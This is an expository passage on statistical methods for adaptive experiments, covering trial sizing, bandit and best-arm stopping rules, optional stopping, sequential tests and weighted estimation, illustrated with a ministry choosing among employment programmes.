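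Manski and Tetenov's approach extends to several treatments. The blood-pressure study compared seven drugs, with between 178 and 188 patients per drug. By their formula, 81 per drug are enough to keep the expected loss below 15 points. The formula's sample sizes are sufficient but may be much larger than necessary, since for two treatments it gives roughly ten times the exact minimum.

All these guarantees assume that participants resemble the people the roll-out will reach. If 5% of jobseekers would never enrol in a trial and the ministry knows nothing about how the programmes would affect them, Manski and Tetenov's limit on the expected loss rises by up to 5 points, however large the trial.

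### Which test-and-roll sizes are defensible

The limit of one-third of the population applies to test-and-roll experiments, in which the planner splits m people equally between two treatments, gives everyone else the one that did better and weights everyone's outcomes equally. Kawato and Sakaguchi also prove that no trial size below that limit can be ruled out without further information. Of any two such sizes, the smaller has lower regret when the gap between the treatments is large relative to the noise, and higher regret when it is small.

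The proof weighs the expected loss from adding one more participant to the trial against the benefit. The expected loss is half the gap between the treatments, because the new participant has an even chance of getting the worse one. The benefit is a slightly better choice of treatment for everyone left in the roll-out, plus the expected loss the participant avoids there, since the roll-out might also have used the worse treatment. Once the trial includes a third of the population, the expected loss in the trial exceeds the benefit for every possible gap.

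One-third is therefore a maximum, and the best size can be far smaller. Suppose the population is 20,000, success rates are near 50%, and the ministry is confident that the gap is between 3.5 and 14 percentage points. The defensible sizes then run from 402 to 2,622, compared with a maximum of 6,667. Lowering the largest plausible gap would raise the lower limit of 402, and raising the smallest plausible gap would reduce the upper limit of 2,622.

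The best trial size is closer to the ceiling when outcomes are noisy. In the US job-training data that Kawato and Sakaguchi used, training raised earnings over 30 months by $356 after costs, but earnings had a standard deviation of more than $16,000. For a population of 20,000, the best trial size was 5,712, more than double the 2,622 that is best for a 3.5-point gap in employment. The same ministry could therefore need trials of very different sizes depending on whether it measures earnings or employment.

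The ceiling is lower if the ministry will use the results to choose a programme for each person based on age, education or other characteristics. If the standard deviation of the estimated effect for each type of person falls in proportion to m^(−α), the ceiling is αN/(1 + α), where N is the population. With α = 1/2, the usual rate for simple averages, the ceiling is N/3. Estimates from flexible methods that allow a separate effect for many kinds of people improve more slowly, and with α = 1/4 the ceiling is N/5. The trial should be smaller even though the estimates are worse, because each extra participant improves them by less.

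## Assigning and stopping when participants' outcomes count too

Anscombe's model and Adusumilli's minimax rule cover only two treatments, and the minimax rule leaves out participants' outcomes. Qin and Russo allow any number of treatments and count the outcomes of everyone the planner treats, during the experiment and after it. They also charge for the experiment's length. If the planner will treat n people in all and stops experimenting after τ of them, the aim is to minimise

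total cost = c × (expected τ) + expected regret over all n people.

The constant c is the cost of keeping the experiment open for one more person, in the same units as the outcome. Suppose a follow-up interview costs the ministry the equivalent of 0.1 successes, and the true success rates are 40% for advice, 30% for the grant and 25% for reminders. Each participant on advice then adds 0.1 to the total loss. A participant on the grant adds 0.2, because the grant's success rate is 10 points lower, and one on reminders adds 0.25. Each person in the roll-out adds only the policy regret.

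### Bandits at one extreme, best-arm identification at the other

When c is tiny, almost all of what the planner minimises is regret, and the problem becomes the bandit problem of Lai and Robbins's *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules* (1985). Qin and Russo require c > 0 because a planner who faces no penalty for time has no reason to stop.

When c is very large, every participant costs about the same whichever treatment they get. The planner then wants to find the best treatment with as few participants as possible, which computer scientists call best-arm identification. In the fixed-confidence version, the planner names a tolerated error rate δ, and the rule must choose the best treatment with probability at least 1 − δ whatever the true success rates are. Garivier and Kaufmann (2016), in *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, proved that any such rule needs,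 on average, at least

T × (1 − 2δ) × ln((1 − δ)/δ) participants.

T measures how hard the problem is. For any split of participants between treatments, some other set of success rates with a different best treatment is hardest to tell apart from the true set. The ideal split makes its hardest alternative as easy as possible to rule out, and each participant then adds 1/T of evidence against that alternative. For the ministry's programmes, T is about 200, so with δ = 5% no rule can use fewer than about 530 participants on average.

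Garivier and Kaufmann's rule, Track-and-Stop, comes as close as possible to this minimum as δ approaches zero. After each result, it re-estimates the success rates, recalculates the ideal split and gives the next person the treatment that is furthest below its share. If fewer than about √t of the first t people have received a treatment, the next person gets that treatment instead. This forced exploration rarely matters, but without it the experiment might never end when the second- and third-best treatments are equally good.

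Track-and-Stop ends the experiment once the likelihood ratio between the leading treatment and each rival is high enough. Garivier and Kaufmann trace this rule to a 1959 paper by Herman Chernoff, who used it to test a finite list of hypotheses. For k treatments with yes/no outcomes, they proved that the error rate stays below δ if the experiment stops only when the logarithm of the ratio exceeds ln(2t(k − 1)/δ), where t is the number of participants so far. This holds however the planner assigns people. With that threshold the ministry would need roughly 2,400 participants, over four times the minimum. In their simulations, even a threshold lower than they could justify was stricter than necessary. They also tried a much simpler design, which assigns equal numbers of people to every remaining treatment and drops the worst one when the same likelihood ratio is high enough. It did nearly as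 well as Track-and-Stop.

In Qin and Russo's model the planner doesn't have to choose δ, because the population size n determines how much harm a mistake does. Their stopping rule allows an error rate of at most 1/n.

### A stopping rule for large populations

The rule uses the Z-statistic, which is the difference between two treatments' average outcomes divided by the standard error of that difference. After each participant, the planner compares the leading treatment with every rival and stops when

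½ × (smallest Z)² ≥ ln n + ln(k − 1) + 6 ln(½(ln n + ln(k − 1)) + 2) + 6 ln(ln(t/2) + 1) + 14.

For normally distributed outcomes, half of Z² is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so this is Chernoff's rule with a different threshold. As n grows, the right side grows like ln n and the other terms become small by comparison. Those terms are needed because the planner checks the results after every participant, which creates many chances for a misleading lead.

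With an error rate of 1/n and a gap of 10 points, a wrong choice loses at most 0.1n successes, so the expected loss from choosing wrongly is at most 0.1 of a success in the whole population. Nearly all the expected loss therefore comes from the experiment itself, and it grows in proportion to ln n. Qin and Russo show that no rule can do better in the limit, among rules whose total loss grows more slowly than any power of n whenever one treatment is best.

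### How costs change the assignment

Their main theorem concerns the long-run shares of participants that make this cost as low as possible. It divides the problem into two parts:

- The exploitation rate, which is the best treatment's share, depends on costs.
- Given that rate, the other treatments' shares follow from the balance condition described earlier, under which the evidence against every inferior treatment grows equally fast. Costs play no part in this.

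Let C(j) be the cost of one participant on treatment j, which is c plus the treatment's shortfall. For normal outcomes with equal variances, the exploitation rate p(1) satisfies

p(1) = √[ the sum over inferior treatments of p(j)² × C(j)/C(1) ].

This adds costs to the earlier argument for Glynn and Juneja's shares. Assigning one more person to the best treatment costs C(1), but it allows fewer people to be assigned to the inferior treatments, which saves C(j) for each person no longer needed on treatment j. At the best exploitation rate, the added cost equals the total saving.

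With two treatments, the formula sets the ratio of the best treatment's share of participants to the other's at √(1 + gap/c). If the gap is 0.10, the best treatment gets 59% of participants when c = 0.1 and 91% when c = 0.001. The formula also covers treatments that cost different amounts to deliver. If the planner cares only about finding the best treatment and the inferior one costs four times as much per participant, the best treatment should get twice as many people.

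The next table shows what the theorem implies for the ministry's three programmes if outcomes are normally distributed with equal variances. The last two columns compare the experiment's length and total regret with the lowest achievable value of each.

| c, in successes per participant | Advice | Cash grant | Reminders | Length ÷ shortest | Regret ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 45% | 43% | 12% | 1.00 | 1.69 |
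| 0.1 | 53% | 35% | 11% | 1.03 | 1.49 |
| 0.01 | 73% | 20% | 8% | 1.41 | 1.21 |
| 0.001 | 89% | 8% | 3% | 3.03 | 1.07 |

The lowest total cost under the theorem resembles the Lai–Robbins formula. Each inferior treatment j adds

C(j) / K(θ(j), m(j)) × ln n,

where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and m(j) is the average of treatment j's success rate and the best treatment's, weighted by their shares. As c approaches zero, the best treatment gets nearly everyone, m(j) approaches the best success rate and C(j) approaches the shortfall. What remains is the Lai–Robbins bound on regret.

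Qin and Russo require the expected time until a rule's shares settle to be finite, because eventual convergence alone can leave the expected cost too high. They describe a planner who picks a random number before the experiment, gives that many people the first treatment and ignores their results. The shares still converge to the ideal ones, but if the chance that the number exceeds x is 1/√x, the expected cost grows at least as fast as √n instead of ln n. This kind of rare failure undermined Kasy and Sautmann's original theorem.

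### A coin that depends on costs

A planner could estimate the success rates and solve these equations, but top-two Thompson sampling makes this unnecessary, because it balances the evidence automatically. Only the coin has to change. If i is the leader and j the challenger, Qin and Russo give the next person the leader with probability

p(j)C(j) / [p(i)C(i) + p(j)C(j)],

where the p's are the treatments' shares so far and the C's are the costs estimated from the current averages. They adapted this coin from Qin and You's *Dual-Directed Algorithm Design for Efficient Pure Exploration*, which extends the top-two approach to goals other than finding the single best treatment.

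Suppose c = 0.1, advice leads the grant by 10 points, and advice has had 50% of participants so far and the grant 40%. The probability of choosing advice is (0.4 × 0.2)/(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 62%. If advice had already had 70% of participants and the grant 20%, the probability would be 36%. A treatment is more likely to be chosen if it has had few participants or if participants lose little by being assigned to it, so the shares correct themselves.

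Qin and Russo proved that this method achieves the lowest loss in the limit for normal outcomes when no two treatments have the same mean. They suggest a similar coin for yes/no outcomes, but it is an open question whether it has the same guarantee. The ministry's outcomes are yes/no, so for now it would rely on the normal approximation.

### Trading length against regret

The table for the ministry shows that a large cut in the length of the experiment can cost little in regret. Qin and Russo prove a general version for normal outcomes with equal variances. If the evidence is balanced and the exploitation rate is β, where β is at least one-third, then in the limit

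length ≤ shortest possible length ÷ (1 − β), and

regret ≤ lowest possible regret ÷ β.

With β = 0.5, neither length nor regret is more than double its minimum. With β = 0.9, regret is at most 11% above its minimum, and length is at most ten times its minimum. At β = 1, which is ordinary Thompson sampling, the bound on length is infinite. This is unavoidable, because achieving the lowest possible regret requires an experiment far longer than any multiple of ln n.

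The bound on regret comes from counting how many people get each inferior treatment. With outcome variance σ², treatment j gets about

(2σ² ln n / gap²) × (1 + p(j)/β) people.

The first factor is the Lai–Robbins number, which would be enough if the planner knew the best treatment's average exactly. The second allows for uncertainty about that average. Since p(j) is at most 1 − β, the second factor is at most 1/β.

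With only two treatments, the regret is exactly 1/β times its minimum. The bound on length is usually loose and is nearly exact only when many rivals are equally good. For the ministry's programmes, β = 0.9 raises regret by 6% and makes the experiment 3.4 times as long as the shortest one, while the bound allows ten times. Qin and Russo (2023) had already stressed in an earlier version of the work, *Generalized Objectives in Adaptive Experiments*, that setting the exploitation rate slightly below one shortens the experiment substantially while barely raising regret.

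### A simulation with six treatments

Qin and Russo simulated a population of 100 million people and six treatments with mean outcomes of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Individual outcomes had a standard deviation of 1. They compared top-two Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy, which usually gives the next person the treatment with the highest average outcome so far and otherwise picks a treatment at random. They ran each method 10,000 times, with a range of exploitation rates. Top-two Thompson sampling gave much shorter experiments and much lower regret. Lowering its exploitation rate from near 1 greatly shortened the experiment and had little effect on regret.

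The following figures come from applying their large-population formulas to the same six treatments. Regret is in units of the outcome, summed over all 100 million people.

| Exploitation rate | Participants | Total regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4,200 | 620 |
| 0.50 | 4,200 | 580 |
| 0.70 | 5,500 | 490 |
| 0.90 | 14,200 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 135,500 | 420 |

Going from 0.99 to 0.7 shortens the experiment by 96% and raises regret by about 65 units, which is negligible in a population of this size. Going below 0.5 gains almost nothing.

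Epsilon-greedy does worse than top-two Thompson sampling because it explores all the inferior treatments equally. If it picks at random 40% of the time, the best treatment eventually gets about 67% of participants and every other treatment gets 6.7%. Under top-two Thompson sampling with an exploitation rate of 0.7, the closest rival gets 22% and the worst treatment 0.7%. By the balance formula, epsilon-greedy needs about 2.8 times as many participants to gather the same evidence that the best treatment beats its closest rival.

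The simulation stopped when the smallest Z-statistic passed about 5.9, a heuristic threshold. The theorem's threshold of about 11 would have made the experiments more than three times as long, because the required length grows with the square of Z.

### How large a large population has to be

The theorem's threshold is a more serious problem for a ministry than for a simulation. With two treatments, a million people to treat and 1,000 participants so far, the right side of the stopping rule is 52.8, so the planner needs a Z-statistic above 10.3 before stopping. Only 13.8 of the 52.8 comes from ln n, and a threshold of ln n alone would require a Z-statistic of only 5.3. Requiring 10.3 instead roughly quadruples the number of participants needed. The other terms become negligible only as the population tends to infinity, and the population would have to exceed 10¹⁹ for ln n to make up even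 half of the threshold.

Even ln n alone can be far too strict. For the earlier planner who knew that the gap was two points, Kawato and Sakaguchi's formula gave a best trial of about 20,000 people out of a million, or a Z of only 2.8. If the trial is small relative to the population, the best Z depends on n × gap², not on n alone. The theorem holds the gap fixed while n grows, so the ratio of ln(n × gap²) to ln n approaches 1, but in real populations the two can be far apart.

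The next table compares three ways of setting trial size. It assumes two programmes with success rates near 50%, an even split and no fieldwork costs. The last two columns also assume that the observed gap equals the true one.

| People to treat | True gap | Best trial if the gap is known | Stopping at ln n | Stopping at the full threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 points | 2,600 | never stops | never stops |
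| 1,000,000 | 2 points | 20,000 | 69,000 | 281,000 |
| 100,000 | 10 points | 970 | 2,300 | 10,300 |
| 100,000,000 | 10 points | 2,300 | 3,700 | 12,100 |

In the second row, using the full threshold would lose about 2,800 successes among participants, while the 20,000-person trial loses 246 in total, including those from wrong choices. A planner who doesn't know the gap can't quite match that, but wouldn't need to enrol more than a quarter of the population.

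The rule does even worse when two programmes are equally good. The 1/n error rate means that it will almost certainly never stop, so the whole population ends up in the experiment. With 100,000 people and interviews that each cost the equivalent of 0.1 successes, the ministry would lose the equivalent of 10,000 successes. The expected loss under the minimax rule in this case was 181. *Optimal Best-Arm Identification under Fixed Confidence with Multiple Optima* (2025) adapts Track-and-Stop to ties, but it assumes that the experimenter knows how many treatments tie for best, which a ministry would not know.

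### Which theory fits which planner

The rules differ so much because they are designed for different kinds of large problem. In Qin and Russo's theory, the success rates stay fixed while the population grows. Any given gap between the rates eventually becomes easy to detect, and a mistake in the roll-out does far more harm than adding a few participants to the experiment, so the planner should make such mistakes very rare. If the experiment's size grows like ln n, increasing the population from a million to a billion makes the experiment only about 1.5 times as large.

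Adusumilli lets the gap between treatments shrink as the roll-out grows, so it stays barely worth detecting. The same increase in population therefore makes the minimax trial 100 times larger and leaves its worst-case error rate at 23.5%. Adusumilli notes that with a fixed gap and a large enough sample, finding the better treatment is trivial, and many rules do it with negligible loss. Qin and Russo distinguish between those rules by the losses they incur during the trial.

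Both results are correct, and a planner can get a rough idea of which one applies by calculating

gap × √n ÷ (2 × standard deviation of the outcome).

This is the Z-statistic the planner would expect from an evenly split trial of the whole population. In the table above it is about 2, 20, 32 and 1,000. The trial suggested by ln n is less than twice the size of the best one only in the last case. A planner should therefore rely on the large-population theory for stopping only if this number is in the hundreds and the experiment is cheap to run.

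Most ministries are instead much closer to Adusumilli's case, with 10,000 to a million people and plausible gaps of a few points between treatments. The cost of interviews moves them closer still. Qin and Russo warn against using their results when the population is small, experimenting is expensive or the treatments are almost indistinguishable. It may then be better to roll out a slightly inferior treatment quickly.

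How well Qin and Russo's assumptions fit depends on the size of the differences between treatments as well as the size of the population. They fit well when a web company is choosing among quite different designs for 100 million users, but may fit less well when the same company tests tiny changes. Adusumilli cites a report that even hundreds of millions of users were not enough for Google to detect some of the effects it was interested in, and notes that differences between website versions are typically five points or less.

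Large-population theory can still produce rules that work in smaller experiments. In *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, Lai proposed bandit rules, based on upper confidence bounds, for experiments with a known number of people. The rules are optimal in the limit as that number grows, from both Bayesian and frequentist points of view, and they performed very well in simulations with moderate numbers of people.

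The ministry can also use Qin and Russo's assignment method without their threshold. With three or more programmes, it could assign people with the cost-dependent coin and use the Bayesian calculation described earlier to stop when another wave is worth less than it costs. Nobody has proved that this combination is optimal, so the ministry should first simulate it with success rates it considers plausible. Qin and Russo already recommend simulating several values of c and choosing the one whose balance of length and regret suits the planner. With only two programmes, the ministry has better-tested options. It can use Chernoff and Petkau's boundary if the main concern about continuing is participants' outcomes, or the minimax rule if it is the cost of fieldwork.

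## Estimates and error rates after adaptive assignment and early stopping

The ministry can use the rules so far to choose which programme to roll out, but it will usually also want to know how well that programme works, for instance to decide whether the extra jobs justify the cost. Standard averages, confidence intervals and significance tests can be misleading here because they assume the results did not influence the sample size or the assignment shares.

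### Repeated looks and lucky winners

Suppose two programmes are equally good. The ministry tests for a difference at the 5% level after each of several equal waves and stops as soon as the result is significant. The chance of a false positive is 5% with one test, 8% with two, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 32% with fifty. If the ministry never gave up, it would be certain to find a significant difference eventually, because the Z-statistic would cross any fixed threshold by chance. Five separate trials with fresh participants would give at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five tests within one trial do so less often because each test reuses the earlier data.

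Early stopping also exaggerates the winner's effect. Suppose programme A is truly 5 points better than programme B, success rates are near 50%, and the ministry checks the results at 200 people per programme, stopping if the gap is significant. The observed gap has a standard error of 5 points, so it must reach 9.8 points, nearly twice the true gap, to be significant. About 17% of trials stop at this check with A ahead, and their average observed gap is 12.5 points. In trials that continue to 400 people per programme, the average is 4.3 points, slightly too low because the gaps in their first halves were smaller than usual.

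### Why neglected treatments look worse than they are

Adaptive assignment creates a bias of its own, even when the ministry fixes the sample size in advance. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with three participants. One gets advice, one gets the grant, and the third gets whichever did better, or advice if the results were the same. The true success rates are 40% for advice and 30% for the grant.

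Advice fails and the grant succeeds in 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of cases. The third person then gets the grant, and the observed rate for advice stays at zero. A second person on advice would have raised it to 20% on average, so the expected observed rate for advice is 0.18 × 20 = 3.6 points too low. In the same cases, the grant's second participant lowers its observed rate from 100% to 65% on average, so the grant's expected observed rate is 0.18 × 35 = 6.3 points too low.

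Nie and colleagues prove that treatment averages are biased downwards under any assignment rule with two properties. A higher average must never make a treatment less likely to be given to the next person, and when a treatment isn't chosen, its results must not affect which of the others is. Greedy rules, Thompson sampling and several upper-confidence-bound rules qualify. The bias arises because a treatment with lucky early results gets more participants, which brings its average back towards the truth, while one with unlucky early results gets few, so its average stays too low.

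The bias can be larger for a slightly inferior treatment than for a much worse one, as it was in simulations by Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019) in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*. Thompson sampling drops a very bad treatment so quickly that most of the data on it come from the early period, when assignment hardly depends on results.

A larger example, adapted from Hadad and colleagues, has 1,000 participants and two programmes that both succeed half the time. The ministry splits the first 500 people equally, then assigns 90% of the rest to the programme that is ahead. On average, the halfway leader finishes with an observed success rate of 50.6% and the other programme with 48.5%, a gap of 2.1 points even though the programmes are equally effective. A programme named in advance could be either the leader or the other one, and its observed rate is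 on average about 0.4 points below the true 50%.

Adaptive assignment can also raise the false positive rate of significance tests. Li, Rafferty and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistically Reliable Optimization Framework for Bandit Experiments in Scientific Discovery*, applied an ordinary one-sided 5% test to simulated bandit data with two identical treatments. In one setting, the test falsely detected a difference 10.8% of the time.

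### The dispute over optional stopping

Optional stopping means deciding from the results so far whether to collect more data, and statisticians have long disagreed about whether it calls for a correction. Suppose 9 of 20 people on a new scheme find work, compared with 25% on the existing scheme. A one-sided p-value is the chance of a result at least this good if the new scheme were no better. If the ministry had planned to enrol 20 people, the p-value is 4.1%. If it had planned to stop at the eleventh failure, the p-value is 2.9%. With a flat prior, the posterior for the new scheme's success rate is Beta(10, 12) under either plan.

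Adusumilli, Gu and Tao (2026), in *Empirical Bayes for Compound Adaptive Experiments*, set out why the plan drops out. The probability of the full record, given the true success rate θ, is a product of two parts. One is the probability of the outcomes given θ. The other is the probability that the experimenter would have continued after each earlier result and stopped after the last one. The second part depends on the results but not directly on θ, so it multiplies the likelihood of every θ by the same number and cancels in Bayes' rule. The same argument covers adaptive assignment. It has four premises:

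- The experimenter decides whom to assign and when to stop using only the recorded results and outside chance, such as a coin toss, with no private knowledge of the effects.
- Given θ, each new outcome is independent of the earlier ones.
- The analyst has all the data.
- The prior and the model for the outcomes represent what the analyst believes, and do not change with the stopping rule.

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) tested the conclusion by simulation. Half the simulated experiments had no effect and half had an effect of 0.4 standard deviations. Each stopped when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or at 25 observations. Whatever the final odds, they matched the actual proportions of experiments with and without an effect. For example, among experiments that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 against an effect, about 3.5 times as many had no effect as had one. When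 Rouder instead stopped experiments at p < 0.05, the posterior odds were still accurate, but 11.5% of the experiments with no effect produced a significant result.

Frequentists reply that a posterior can be accurate on average over the prior and still mislead at a particular true value. With a flat prior on the gap between two programmes, a 97.5% posterior probability that A is better corresponds to a Z-statistic of 1.96. A ministry that stops when either programme reaches 97.5% is therefore running the repeated 5% test, with the same 14% rate of false claims after five looks.

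De Heide and Grünwald (2020) criticise the fourth premise in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. Rouder's check draws the true effects from the same prior the analyst uses, but most analysts use default priors, chosen for convenience, which they would not bet on. De Heide and Grünwald show that with such priors, the posterior odds can be wrong under optional stopping if the true effect is fixed at some plausible value. Some default priors cannot be checked in Rouder's way because their probabilities do not add up to one. Others depend on the design of the experiment, so the posterior depends on the stopping rule.

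A wrong prior does the most harm in small samples, and optional stopping often ends a trial while the sample is still small. Suppose true gaps between programmes have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the ministry uses a flat prior. If it stops at a Z-statistic of 2 with 200 people per programme, it calculates a 97.7% probability that the leading programme is better, when the correct probability is 77%. With 4,000 people per programme and the same Z-statistic, the correct probability is 96%, close to the ministry's figure.

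Given a prior, the stopping rule adds no information about which programme is better, as Bayesians argue. A ministry with a realistic prior can therefore choose its roll-out from the posterior without any correction. Critics correctly object that the rule changes how often a procedure leads to false claims when the truth is fixed. This matters to a regulator or a journal, which has no reason to accept the ministry's prior.

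### Tests that allow for repeated looks

Medical trials usually handle interim analyses with group-sequential boundaries, which set a higher threshold at each look than a single analysis would use, so that the false-positive rate over the whole trial stays at 5%. In 1977, Stuart Pocock proposed using the same threshold at every look. Two years later, Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts very high and falls. The table gives the thresholds for five equally spaced looks.

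| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

Stopping boundaries require a larger maximum sample than a fixed trial. To distinguish success rates of 40% and 30% with 90% power, the fixed trial needed 473 people per programme. With five looks, the maximum rises to about 571 under Pocock's boundary and 485 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Pocock's boundary makes early stopping much easier, since a gap of about 15 percentage points is enough at the first look, compared with 31 under O'Brien and Fleming's. Both boundaries assume fixed assignment shares, and their standard versions require the looks to be scheduled in advance. They control false positives but don't correct the exaggerated effects reported by trials that stop early.

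A ministry that wants to check its results at any time needs an always-valid method, also called anytime-valid. One such method uses the Bayes factor, the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. If there is no gap, the Bayes factor in favour of a gap behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20. If the ministry rejects "no gap" only when the Bayes factor reaches 20, its false-positive rate is therefore at most 5%, however often it checks.

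Applying the same test to every possible gap, and keeping the gaps that it has not rejected, gives a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals that all contain the true gap with probability at least 95%. If the estimated gap has sampling variance v, one version for normally distributed outcomes and an even split is

estimate ± √(2v × (v + τ²)/τ² × [ln 20 + ½ ln((v + τ²)/v)]),

where τ is a number that the ministry chooses beforehand to set the sample size at which the interval is relatively narrow. With τ at 5 points and success rates near 50%, the interval after 1,000 people per programme is ±6.8 points, compared with ±4.4 for an ordinary interval. The ministry would need about 2.4 times as many people to get the same width at a sample size fixed in advance. After only 200 people per programme, the interval is ±18.3 points, compared with ±9.8.

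Always-valid methods can also work with adaptive assignment. Imbens and colleagues develop approximate confidence sequences for experiments with many treatments, where the experimenter may choose both whom to assign and when to stop. These sequences do not require knowing the distribution of each treatment's outcomes.

When only the assignment is adaptive, an analyst can instead find the right threshold by simulation. Li and colleagues pool all the outcomes to estimate one common distribution. They then simulate the experiment many times with the same assignment algorithm, drawing every treatment's outcomes from that distribution, and record the test statistic each time. They set the new threshold at the value that only 5% of these statistics exceed. In the setting where the ordinary test had a false-positive rate of 10.8%, this reduced it to 4.9%. The method assumes that, under the null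 hypothesis, all treatments have the same distribution of outcomes, not just the same mean.

Li and colleagues also prove that, for two fully specified hypotheses, the ordinary likelihood ratio remains the best test statistic under any assignment algorithm. The algorithm cancels from the ratio for the same reason that the stopping rule cancels from the posterior. But the algorithm still affects how often the ratio is large by chance, so the threshold must change.

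### Weighting by the assignment probability

Inverse-probability weighting removes the bias from adaptive assignment by giving more weight to outcomes from assignments that were less likely. To estimate a treatment's success rate, the ministry gives each participant a score. A participant who had a 10% chance of getting the treatment scores 1/0.1 = 10 if they got it and found work, and zero otherwise. If the true success rate is 40%, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.4 × 10 = 0.4. The expected score equals the true rate for every participant, regardless of earlier results, so the average score is an unbiased estimate of the success rate.

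This score has a variance of 3.84, compared with 0.24 for an ordinary outcome with a 40% success rate. The augmented version reduces the variance by starting from a prediction m based on earlier participants. The score is m for people who did not get the treatment, and m + (outcome − m)/probability for those who did. With m = 0.4, the three possible scores are 6.4, −3.6 and 0.4. Their average is still 0.4, but the variance falls to 2.4. A poor prediction increases the variance without causing bias. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) justifies both estimators using only the random assignment, when the target is the average outcome among the participants.

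An ordinary confidence interval requires an approximately normal estimate, which unbiased scores do not guarantee. In the 1,000-person example, inverse-probability weighting gives the two halves of the experiment equal weight. The trailing programme has only 50 people in the second half, so its overall estimate has a standard error of 3.9 points, compared with 2.0 for the leader's. Either programme might lead or trail depending on early luck, so over repeated experiments each programme's estimate follows a mixture of a narrow distribution and a wide one, which is not normal.

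Hadad and colleagues restore the estimate's normal distribution by weighting the scores a second time. If a participant had probability e of getting the treatment, the variance of the augmented score is about σ²/e, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. The estimate is the weighted average of the scores with weights h, and early luck makes its distribution non-normal when the sum of h²/e varies from one experiment to the next. The simplest solution is to make h proportional to √e, so that h²/e is the same for everyone and the sum is fixed. In the example, scores from the first half get a weight of √0.5, and the trailing programme's scores from the second half get √0.1.

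| In the 1,000-person example | Plain average | Inverse-probability weighting | Weights proportional to √e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half's share of the trailing programme's estimate | 17% | 50% | 31% |
| Standard error, trailing programme | 2.9 points | 3.9 points | 3.1 points |
| Standard error, leading programme | 1.9 points | 2.0 points | 1.9 points |
| Bias for a programme named in advance | −0.4 points | 0 | −0.2 points |

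The adaptive weights recover most of the lost precision and leave a small bias, which disappears as the experiment grows. Hadad and colleagues prefer a second scheme for data from Thompson sampling. It uses the current assignment probability to estimate whether a treatment will keep getting participants, and gives less weight to late, rare observations of treatments that probably won't. In simulations with 100,000 participants, its intervals had roughly correct coverage even when the worst treatment had only about 50 people. Ordinary intervals around plain averages contained the true value far too rarely when the treatments were similar.

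All these methods require assignment probabilities that are known and above zero. If the true probability was 5% and the analyst divides by 10%, that part of an inverse-probability estimate will be half as large as it should be. If the probability was zero, nobody got the treatment and there are no outcomes to weight. The methods fail with deterministic rules such as KL-UCB because those rules create zero probabilities. Thompson sampling and exploration sampling provide usable probabilities, but the ministry needs to save them at each wave. It should also set a minimum probability, since a programme that never comes out best in several thousand posterior draws would otherwise get a probability of zero.

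The minimum assignment probability may shrink over time, but the proof by Hadad and colleagues requires the probability for participant t to stay above some constant times t^(−α), with α below 1. Rules that attain the Lai–Robbins bound reduce it roughly in proportion to 1/t, which is just too fast.

Weighting also doesn't correct for picking out the leader afterwards. With inverse-probability weighting, the halfway leader in the example still finishes 1.8 points ahead on average. The weighted intervals are also valid only at a sample size fixed beforehand. A ministry that adapts the assignment and also stops early would do better to put a confidence sequence around each plain average. Hadad and colleagues found these sequences conservative and often wide, but they need no assignment probabilities and work even with deterministic rules. They require a known limit on the outcomes or their variance,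 which yes/no outcomes always have.

### What precise estimates cost the participants

Better analysis cannot make up for data the ministry did not collect. If m people get an inferior treatment with shortfall Δ, the experiment loses mΔ successes, and the standard error of that treatment's success rate is about σ/√m. Halving the standard error therefore quadruples the loss. *Design-Based Bandits Under Network Interference* (2025) finds a similar trade-off when one person's treatment can affect another's outcome. If the estimation error shrinks as fast as 1/√n, the rate under an equal split, regret must grow in proportion to n.

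A design is Pareto optimal if no other design improves either regret or precision without worsening the other. *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design* gives a necessary and sufficient condition for Pareto optimality, and a design that planners can tune to the balance they want between regret and precision. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (2026) extends the idea to treatments made up of several components.

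*Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* combines the two aims into one number, a weighted sum of the treatments' standard errors and the average regret per participant. With N participants, the best design gives each inferior treatment about

(λσ / (2(1 − λ)Δ))^(2/3) × N^(2/3) people,

where λ is the weight on precision. This is far more than the log N people of a good bandit rule but still a vanishing share of N. The table applies the full solution to the ministry's programmes with 10,000 participants and λ = 1/2. It ignores any precision lost through adaptive assignment.

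| Design | People on the grant | People on reminders | Standard errors (grant, reminders) | Jobs lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai–Robbins bound | 426 | 185 | 2.2 and 3.2 points | 70 |
| Joint objective | 790 | 585 | 1.6 and 1.8 points | 167 |
| Equal split | 3,333 | 3,333 | 0.8 and 0.8 points | 833 |

A ministry does not have to solve for these numbers during the experiment. *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* proves that, as N grows, a simple mixture achieves the same rate of improvement. With probability proportional to t^(−1/3), participant t enters an exploration lottery over all the treatments. Otherwise, Thompson sampling or another good bandit rule selects the treatment. If the lottery gives every treatment a fixed chance, this mixture also meets the minimum that Hadad and colleagues need for their intervals.

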